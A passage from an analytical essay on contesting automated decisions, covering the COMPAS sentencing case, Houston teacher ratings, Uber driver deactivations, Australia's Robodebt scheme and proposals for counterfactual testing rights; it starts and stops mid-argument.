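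Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) criticised an assumption behind reason codes, that people can change one feature at a time. Regulation B's commentary adds to the difficulty by advising lenders to give no more than about four reasons. As V points out, if more than four reasons each bar an applicant separately, she could fix every reason listed and still be refused. V suggests that letters about eligibility name every reason or say that more than one applies. The second option takes one sentence and would at least warn the housing family not to spend its savings yet.

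### Advice that fits the rule, and the rule itself

A benefit letter is also meant to show that the law allows the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system to check this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translates the CalFresh regulations into logical conditions, and a separate program tests whether the county's explanation and the facts of the case are together consistent with those conditions. If they are not, it identifies the provision that causes the conflict.

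They applied it to 50 disputed cases from the state's published appeal decisions and found explanations that seemed reasonable to readers but violated legal requirements. Finding a violation gives the applicant, or the judge hearing an appeal, a specific provision to ask about. It doesn't show that the county was wrong to refuse, because a correct decision can come with a bad explanation. The researchers had to reconstruct the counties' explanations from the appeal decisions, and people who appeal may have received worse letters than everyone else, so the cases are little evidence of what CalFresh letters are like in general.

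V's test and this one catch different failures. A letter could cite a valid legal ground and still give useless advice, as the one about the family's assets did, or it could give advice that works without citing any law. Both tests take the rules as given. V asks how to satisfy them, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla ask whether the agency's explanation is consistent with them.

Suppose the family in the housing example receives a letter giving both reasons, sells its home, brings its remaining assets below $100,000 and moves into public housing. The explanation has worked as intended. But the family has made all the changes, and nobody has had to defend the limit or say why $99,000 in savings is acceptable and $101,000 is not. People can sometimes use a counterfactual as evidence that a decision was wrong, but this one would only confirm that the authority had applied its rule. If the family thinks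 the rule is unfair, it has to take that argument to the legislators and federal officials who set the limit, because the housing office that sent the letter cannot change it.

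## Court challenges to teacher ratings, sentencing scores and care hours

To get a wrong decision reversed, a person needs evidence of the mistake and someone with the power to correct it. In the 2010s, teachers in Texas, a convicted man in Wisconsin and home-care patients in Arkansas went to court over scores and formulas they could not properly check, and the courts responded very differently.

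### Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a "value-added" model, which estimates a teacher's effect on students' test results. The software company SAS compared the growth in each teacher's students' scores with the state average, divided the difference by its margin of uncertainty, and used the result to give the teacher one of five ratings. In 2012 the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

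The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014 to stop the district from using the scores to end teachers' contracts, arguing that teachers had no way to check them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a teacher received a general description of the method, a guide to reading her report and a list of the students linked to her. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores itself. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could but still could not reproduce the scores.

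The court relied largely on the district's admissions that mistakes could happen and that it would not promptly correct them. It did not identify any wrong scores. To change one teacher's data, the district would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could have changed every other teacher's rating. So even with a full explanation of the calculation, a teacher could not have verified her score without the data behind everyone else's.

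In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' case proceed, applying the reasoning from an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, and an appeals court ruled that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a chance to retest the samples. Smith wrote that if a public agency cannot use a secret algorithm without violating people's rights, it has to give up the policy. Under that approach, SAS could keep its code secret.

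Smith rejected the teachers' other main argument, that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He held that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The district would have had to let teachers check the calculation, but it did not have to convince the court that the scores were a good way to judge them. Education Week (2017) reported that the method put some groups, including teachers of pupils still learning English, at risk of lower scores, and a correct calculation would not have removed that risk.

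The district settled that October and agreed not to use the method, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The teachers got rid of the scores but never received an explanation they could check. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended value-added dismissals in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

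### Eric Loomis's risk score

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

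Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing without COMPAS. He had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including one that listed 12 previous arrests. He had not seen how COMPAS weighted the answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the state's supreme court that he could check the answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. This was more than the Houston teachers could do, but it did not address his complaint about the weights. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men.

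No mistake in Loomis's answers came to light, and the court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but must not treat them as decisive, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also warn judges about the tool's limits. At the time, those limits included its secret weights, the lack of a study testing it on Wisconsin's population, and research suggesting that it might disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. A judge may give a score less weight after reading these warnings, but they don't allow a defendant to check whether his own score is right.

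Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief, but the court refused it over her objection. In Bovens's terms, the court was a forum that could question and judge, but it did not hear from the company best able to answer.

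The outcome also depended on how much the score had influenced the sentence. The trial judge said afterwards that Loomis's sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score, and the supreme court accepted this. Houston's school district had similarly described its scores as just one factor, but Smith did not believe that hearing officers could freely ignore them, given the district's dismissal policies. Loomis had no comparable policy to cite and no presumption in his favor like the one in the SCHUFA cases.

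In October 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the secrecy had violated his rights. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as washing and eating. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment, and many people lost hours of care. Patients represented by Legal Aid of Arkansas asked a state court to stop the cuts, arguing that the state had adopted the algorithm without giving the public proper notice.

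The lawsuit allowed the patients' lawyers to question the people responsible for the system, which revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, usually too few. An accurate account of the program's calculation would not have been enough for a patient to find the error, because the patient would also have needed to know what the formula was supposed to do.

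In 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm until it had followed the proper procedure for adopting a new rule. The patients won because the state had not given public notice, which was unrelated to the mistake.

### "Why this decision?" and "was it correct?"

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) separates two questions a person might ask about a decision, why it was made and whether it was correct. An organisation can answer the first with reasons it selects itself. People need evidence to answer the second, which they might get by verifying the inputs, comparing their treatment with that of others, or testing how the system responds to different inputs. Loomis could verify his inputs, but he could not make comparisons or run tests.

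Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, most of them in the United States. They include lawsuits, government investigations and formal complaints. He counted a challenge as successful if it led, for example, to a court victory, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of the 168 disputes, 120 had ended:

| Challengers' access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
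|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The six claims that failed despite full access were all against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and evidence cannot help people win a claim that the law does not recognise.

Only 1 of 11 challengers without access succeeded, but these cases are not a random sample of such disputes. Lawyers turn away people whose claims they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to grant access when a case already looks strong. Stewart accepts that this selection almost certainly explains the pattern, and he does not claim that access causes success. Even if the sample were random, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. Stewart also classified every case himself, without a second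 person to check his judgments.

Even the number 11 is uncertain. Stewart lists 14 completed disputes without access, one of them successful, but in his text he describes challengers in three of the losing cases as having access, which would explain the difference. Three other losses, in disputes between drivers and ride-hailing companies, were decided on arbitration agreements, so they reveal little about the role of evidence. Stewart also lists Loomis as having no access, although his own definition counts obtaining an individual risk score as partial access. The one success came when California's unemployment agency reversed mass account lockouts because of a public outcry rather than legal arguments.

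The data on explanations are even more limited. All four challengers who received detailed explanations but had no access lost. Among those with access, about 93% succeeded whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. This fits Stewart's view that evidence matters more than explanation, but four cases are too few to establish it.

Stewart's list does not include Houston, where teachers lacked the evidence to check their scores but still got the policy dropped, because that lack of evidence was their complaint. Stewart's success rates are a weaker argument for access than his point that a court should reject a claim because the evidence does not support it, rather than because the organisation being challenged withheld the evidence.

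### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals and LIME cannot establish that a particular decision was wrong. If LIME shows a refused applicant that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she has reason to think the model is wrong about some applicants with files like hers, because most people would expect the opposite. But the model may still be right about her. Most predictive models make some mistakes, and a bank cannot reverse every decision on a case similar to one the model gets wrong. Her expectation could also be mistaken. For example, a higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but some people with very high incomes have irregular earnings.

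They recommend giving people four things instead:

- the input values the system used, so that people can correct them;
- information on whether equally good models disagree about them;
- a limited number of test queries, to see whether corrected values would change the result;
- a chance to add facts that the system did not consider.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that perform equally well overall make different predictions about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and these choices can change the decision.

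Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her, and picks one at random. If she should get the loan by the bank's own standard, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if she should not, 30 are. The bank therefore accepts at least a 30% risk of misjudging her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the minimum risk is the share of models that approve or the share that refuse, whichever is smaller.

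This gives her a good reason to demand a review, but it does not prove that the bank was wrong to refuse her, since the majority may be right. Agreement among the models does not prove that a decision was correct either. If her file contains someone else's missed payments, all 100 models may refuse her for the same bad reason, so the proof assumes that the data about her are accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the models sampled at random and built independently of her data, which would make it harder for a bank to choose models that agree with its decision.

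The fourth item matters because an automated system usually considers only a fixed set of inputs. A student accused of cheating might have early drafts that prove she wrote her essay, but the detection software doesn't accept them as input. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision maker who uses extra information perfectly will, on average, make no more mistakes than before, but in practice the student has to persuade a person that her drafts matter.

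### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote ask how well counterfactuals would help people challenge three kinds of faulty decision.

Employers that used personality tests rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs. To challenge the rejections as discrimination, he would need to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his disorder had lowered his result and was irrelevant to the work. An employer could instead truthfully tell him that he would have got an interview with more experience.

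Checking one characteristic at a time may also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing every combination of changes takes three tests for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern may be sound for most people. But it fails to generalise to this patient, who has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. If he learns that the model would have rated him low-risk if he had eaten meat, he has grounds to object, provided he knows enough medicine to make the connection.

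**Errors in data or calculation.** A bank might refuse a mortgage because it wrongly recorded the applicant's debts as too high relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio, so Huang and Grote would prefer that the bank show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, to stop decision makers from providing only those that suit them. Behm could have asked about his personality test and then his race. Caseworkers would help people work out what to ask, much as a doctor asks about habits the patient had not thought to mention.

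Stewart proposes a similar right, which he calls "counterfactual interrogation". After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see how the score changed. If a change that should be irrelevant reversed the decision or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, she could appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

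In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 in a hiring system that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This suggests age discrimination, but the employer might answer that a more recent degree reflects more current training. Stewart would let an adjudicator decide whether that reason is legitimate.

Test queries work best for systems that assess each person separately. With a right to run them, Loomis could have changed "male" to "female" and seen how much his score moved. The Houston teachers would have gained much less, because each teacher's score depended on data about everyone else.

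### Cost, gaming and burden

These proposals would cost organisations money because they would have to train additional models, keep old versions available and respond to the facts that people submit. Stewart expects the cost to be manageable because few people would use the right. He estimates that Americans file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, equivalent to 4% of people with active credit, at a cost of $5 to $10 each. But use could be low because people are afraid or don't know how to object, in which case the cost would be low partly because the scheme was failing them. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that if an organisation cannot afford to give people the evidence they need to contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate them. They also argue that people in the EU may already be entitled to such evidence as part of their right to contest automated decisions.

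People could also use test queries to manipulate the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a typical model. A few queries can be enough to reveal a simple rule, though. The applicant whose bank subtracts 10 points per missed payment could work out both weights from her own score and two queries. But to benefit, she would still have to earn more or pay on time, and the bank presumably wants borrowers to do both.

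Manipulation is more serious when people can change a system's inputs without changing anything that matters, as a fraudster might. For fraud detection, Stewart would give access only to licensed representatives, and only after a delay. Huang and Grote add that better-off people are usually better placed to exploit what they learn, which could increase inequality. They also warn that repeated queries could expose private information or let someone copy the model. Limiting queries reduces these risks but also makes real mistakes harder to find.

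A company could also cheat by programming its system to treat test queries fairly while still discriminating against real applicants, as some carmakers programmed engines to behave differently during emissions tests. Stewart suggests surprise inspections and penalties. A regulator would have to carry these out, because an applicant who sees only the test version could not detect the fraud.

The objection about burden is harder to answer. The affected person would have to suspect a mistake, think of a useful test and understand the result, because of a system that somebody else chose to use. Stewart points out that US civil rights groups have long uncovered housing discrimination by sending out matched pairs of applicants, but trained testers do that work, not people looking for a home. He suggests standard tests that run automatically on request, with results in plain language and publicly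 funded help for complicated cases. Together with Huang and Grote's caseworkers, this would take much of the work off the individual, at further cost. Some critics would rather have independent experts approve models before anyone uses them. Huang and Grote object that this removes the individual's ability to act on her own behalf. Advance approval also cannot catch later errors in one person's data, such as a wrong number of arrests in a defendant's file.

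### When an explanation discourages an appeal

All these proposals assume that people with reason to challenge a decision will try to. An experiment by researchers in Dublin suggests that explanations may make them less likely to. As ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reported in November 2026, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest received no explanation.

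On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with one of the outcome. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 with an explanation.

The researchers see this as good news for the courts' legitimacy. If the rulings were sound, the explanations may have spared people pointless appeals. But a general description of how an AI system works, which contains nothing about a person's own case, reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the outcome did. The researchers also found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. People can feel respected by a court that has made a mistake, so much of the added trust may have depended little on whether the ruling was right.

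The participants were imagining a ruling, and real litigants with a lawyer and something to lose might react differently. The reported results do not show whether explanations discouraged justified appeals as much as hopeless ones. Researchers could test this by putting a mistake, such as someone else's debt, into half the rulings and mentioning it in the explanation. If explanations help people judge a ruling, they should reduce appeals against sound rulings and increase appeals against mistaken ones.

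## Uber's driver deactivations and Australia's Robodebt: simple rules without proper review

The Houston teachers and Eric Loomis challenged calculations that a company kept secret, but people have also struggled to challenge rules simple enough to state in a sentence. Two such cases suggest that secrecy and complexity are not the main obstacles to accountability. Uber blocked drivers whose customers kept giving them low ratings, and drivers who complained in 2020 waited until 2026 for a regulator to rule on the blocking. The Australian government spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, worked out what benefits they should have received, and demanded that they repay any excess. That scheme ran for more than four years before a court declared one of its debts invalid.

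### The French drivers' complaint

From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud and temporarily blocked them from earning through the platform. As Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, these included drivers who seemed to have taken detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. The software also blocked drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the Dutch data protection authority, removed some of them permanently.

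In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three fines that followed. Uber was fined 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and 290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU. The third fine, announced in August 2026, was for 824,990,000 euros and concerned the automated blocking of drivers.

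The Dutch authority found two breaches. Uber had let software alone make decisions with serious consequences, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits, and it had told drivers too little about those decisions. A spokesman for the authority said drivers could not properly understand or challenge the decisions without knowing more about the reasons, as Newman (2026) reports in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*.

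A better explanation would have addressed only the second breach. Suppose the software blocks a driver for taking a detour around a closed road. If Uber tells her which trip looked suspicious, she knows what to say in her defence. But she also needs someone to consider that defence, preferably before she loses a week's income. A driver with low ratings may already know exactly why Uber blocked her and still have no way to object that her customers were unfair.

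Uber disputes the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone Uber temporarily blocked on suspicion of fraud, so it does not show how many people the practice affected.

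Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half of the 4% maximum.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and no court had made a final decision by October 2026. The appeals could take several years. The fine would not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

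### A review that changed nothing

Another group of drivers got a ruling sooner by suing Uber in Amsterdam. Britain's App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company.

One case, concerning four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, involved more than a simple rule. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, an analysis by a law firm, describes software that used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Uber said the decisions were not solely automated, because two employees on its risk team then checked the facts and made the final decision.

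The judges did not accept this for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers to hear their side. The court described the reviews as not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a passage quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account.

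The same software had flagged all four drivers. Explaining all its fraud rules would not have helped the court decide whether an Uber employee had considered a driver's case. The court needed evidence about the employees, such as what they read, whom they contacted and whether they ever disagreed with the software.

The three drivers were also entitled to an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), reports that the court required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The court rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Metikoš welcomes this but objects that the court limited the right to fully automated decisions, so a company that adds a proper human review may not have to explain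 the software to the driver.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with an order to give explanations to two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. By then Uber owed penalties of 584,000 euros, with another 4,000 accruing each day. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the company had sent only more information about the human reviews, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and nothing about how the software had profiled the drivers. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business model.

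### Drivers pool their data

Drivers also want to know how Uber sets their pay and assigns trips. An explanation of a single fare is of limited use because a driver whose income falls cannot tell from her own trips whether demand is down, she has been unlucky, or Uber has changed its formula for everyone.

Drivers have therefore requested their personal data in large numbers and combined the answers, a use that the drafters of this right may not have expected. Uber argued that this was an abuse of the right. The Amsterdam District Court disagreed in 2021 and accepted that unions and other organisations could set up a "data trust" to hold drivers' data, according to the campaigners' account in TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*. In one of the 2023 appeal cases, summarised in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber could not meet its duty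 to provide machine-readable data by sending PDF files. Data in PDFs is hard to compare across large numbers of trips.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and Datta, 2025) analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers, in collaboration with drivers and union organisers. It compares the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the fare and the driver's pay for each trip. Afterwards, drivers earned less and waited longer for jobs, pay became less predictable and more unequal, and Uber kept a larger share. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the number of drivers, but it identifies a specific pattern that Uber can be asked to account for.

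A similar American project collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers to support a campaign for legislation. *FairFare* (2025) reports that customers paid $24.71 on average and drivers received $13.60 before tips, or 55%. The rest included fees and Uber's share.

A Dutch foundation is now using pooled data in court. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, accuses Uber of unlawfully automating pay and trip allocation in seven countries. The foundation asked the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses from data the drivers had obtained through access requests. Oxera's preliminary estimate is that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of 7,508 euros a year. In the UK data, 66.7% lost an average of 5,337 pounds. The claimant commissioned these figures, and drivers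 who request their data may have done worse than those who don't. The Dutch estimate also implies that about half the drivers did not lose money, which no driver could have discovered alone.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses the failures in the Amsterdam case. Under it, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person who can discuss them. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation.

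The directive also requires platforms to give the staff who oversee their systems the authority to override automated decisions, and to protect those staff from dismissal for doing so. A platform could still hire people to approve whatever the software suggests, as Uber's reviewers appeared to do. But a court can examine the reasons a platform gives in a driver's case, and a reply that only repeats the software's accusation would be evidence that nobody had reviewed the case.

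Most EU countries have not yet written these rights into national law. The directive's deadline was 2 December 2026, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that the rest missed it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before the deadline, while France was still drafting one. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) names Lithuania as the fourth. Workers generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it, so French drivers, whose complaint led to the largest fine, still depend on the GDPR.

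### How averaging creates a debt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The department compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two figures differed, it asked people to explain why. If they did not reply or could not provide enough detail, it spread the yearly income evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year.

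Australian law calculates these benefits by the fortnight. Suppose, with simplified rates, that a benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above 100 in that fortnight. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The tax office's record shows only that she earned 26,000 dollars that year.

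| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each of the first 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income in each of the last 13 fortnights | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of the last 13 fortnights | $500 | 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 |
| Benefit paid in each of the last 13 fortnights | $500 | $500 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | 13 × 450 = $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the department demands 5,850 dollars. Averaging would correctly calculate the debt of someone who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits. Both people have the same yearly income, so the department cannot tell from the tax record which of them owes money.

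A letter containing this arithmetic would have been a complete and faithful explanation of the debt. It would have helped the woman spot the mistake, since she knew when she was out of work. But to prove it, she needed payslips or bank records that could be several years old. Before Robodebt, the department's staff had often got these records directly from employers. The new scheme left this work to people like her, who had much less power to demand the records, and it made them disprove debts that the government had not established.

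### Who knew that Robodebt was unlawful

Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with that law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while the departments prepared the proposal for a Cabinet committee. ACS's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that he knew Social Services' position when he did so. The Cabinet then approved the scheme.

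In early 2017, after many recipients had complained publicly, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's report that April criticised unclear letters and poor support for recipients and recommended improvements, but it did not declare the scheme unlawful. The departments therefore received advice on how to explain the debts better, even though many of the debts had no legal basis.

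Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. But decisions at this first level applied only to the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish them. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where a loss would have become public, but it accepted the individual losses and kept using averaging for everyone else.

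Contestability worked for the people who won, but nobody had to answer for the scheme. Later recipients could not easily learn that the tribunal had already rejected the method used against them.

The warnings continued in 2018. An outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The head of the Department of Human Services also raised the scheme's legality with the department's chief lawyer. Averaging went on until November 2019.

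### What stopped it

Legal Aid lawyers in Victoria looked for a case that would produce a public ruling from a federal court. In February 2019 they sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department then recalculated her debt and found she owed nothing, which left little for a court to decide. The lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken towards an alleged debt.

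In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that the scheme was unlawful. The government announced in November that it would stop relying on averaging alone. Later that month it conceded Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid because the averaged income could not establish that she owed it.

A class action won refunds and compensation for other people. The government settled in November 2020, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million of it. The government dropped or refunded the debts and paid 112 million dollars in compensation. Because the case settled before trial, senior officials did not have to explain in court what they had known.

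They did have to explain themselves to a royal commission, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents. Its report in July 2023 described Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal". Evidence from the inquiry also helped the class action's lawyers seek more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars.

In a sealed section of its report, the royal commission had referred six people to the NACC. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that they were five officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme was developed and later became prime minister. The NACC heard from more than 40 witnesses and published its findings in March 2026. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly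 disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* reports that the NACC attributed Morrison's failure to realise that his advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It judged there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because courts cannot use key admissions made during its investigation. An inquiry with special powers to question people may therefore learn what happened without making a criminal conviction more likely.

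### What each forum needed

A description of the algorithm would not have supplied what any of these bodies lacked:

| Forum | What it needed |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Evidence of what Uber's employees did before closing each account |
| Dutch data protection authority | Access to Uber's decision process, and the cooperation that brought it a complaint made in France |
| Australian tribunal | A way to make its rulings public and apply them to similar debts |
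| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Truthful answers about the scheme's legality |
| Federal Court of Australia | A case that did not end when the department dropped one person's debt |
| Royal commission and NACC | Internal documents and the power to question officials |

The Ombudsman was in the most difficult position, because it could not tell from the averaging formula that officials were misleading it. But it could have commissioned its own legal opinion, and a lawyer could have worked from the formula alone. Carney reached his conclusion about averaging without seeing the 2014 advice.

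These cases do not show that opacity is harmless. If Robodebt had used a neural network to estimate people's fortnightly income, Carney might have needed an expert to discover that its figures were guesses, and recipients might have trusted them more. The simple rule made the legal mistake easier to find, but the tribunal could correct it only one debt at a time. For the Uber drivers accused of fraud, by contrast, the Amsterdam court could order the company to explain its software and impose a penalty for each day it refused, but six months after the ruling two of the drivers still did not know why the software had flagged them.

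## Auditors and regulators: fair-lending examinations and the reliability of supplied explanations

Australia's Ombudsman had to rely on officials for a truthful account of Robodebt's legal history. American bank examiners are in a stronger position because they can visit a lender that nobody has complained about, demand its models and data, and run their own tests. Their examinations therefore show what auditors ask for when they have the power to get it.

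In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, for housing, the Fair Housing Act prohibit lenders from discriminating by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Regulators and courts have long distinguished two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on such a characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally, without an adequate business justification.

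### A test that needs no explanation

Suppose a lender approves 60% of its white applicants and 42% of its Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio is the second rate divided by the first, or 42 / 60 = 0.70. Under a common rule of thumb from US guidelines on selecting employees, a ratio below 0.80, or four-fifths, is a sign of possible discrimination.

An auditor needs only a list of decisions and each applicant's race to calculate the ratio. The same decisions would give a ratio of 0.70 whether they came from a neural network, a ten-line formula or a loan officer's instinct.

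The auditor also has to consider chance. With 50 applicants in each group, these rates mean 30 approvals in one group and 21 in the other. Even if the lender treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would appear almost one time in ten. With the same rates and 1,000 applicants in each group, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

A low ratio does not prove that the lender broke the law. The groups may differ in their debts or payment histories, and the lender may be able to justify using those factors. A refused applicant also cannot tell from the ratio whether she would have got the loan if she were white.

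### What lenders prepare for examiners

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Every participant who worked for a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. The teams' procedures varied, but they broadly followed this order:

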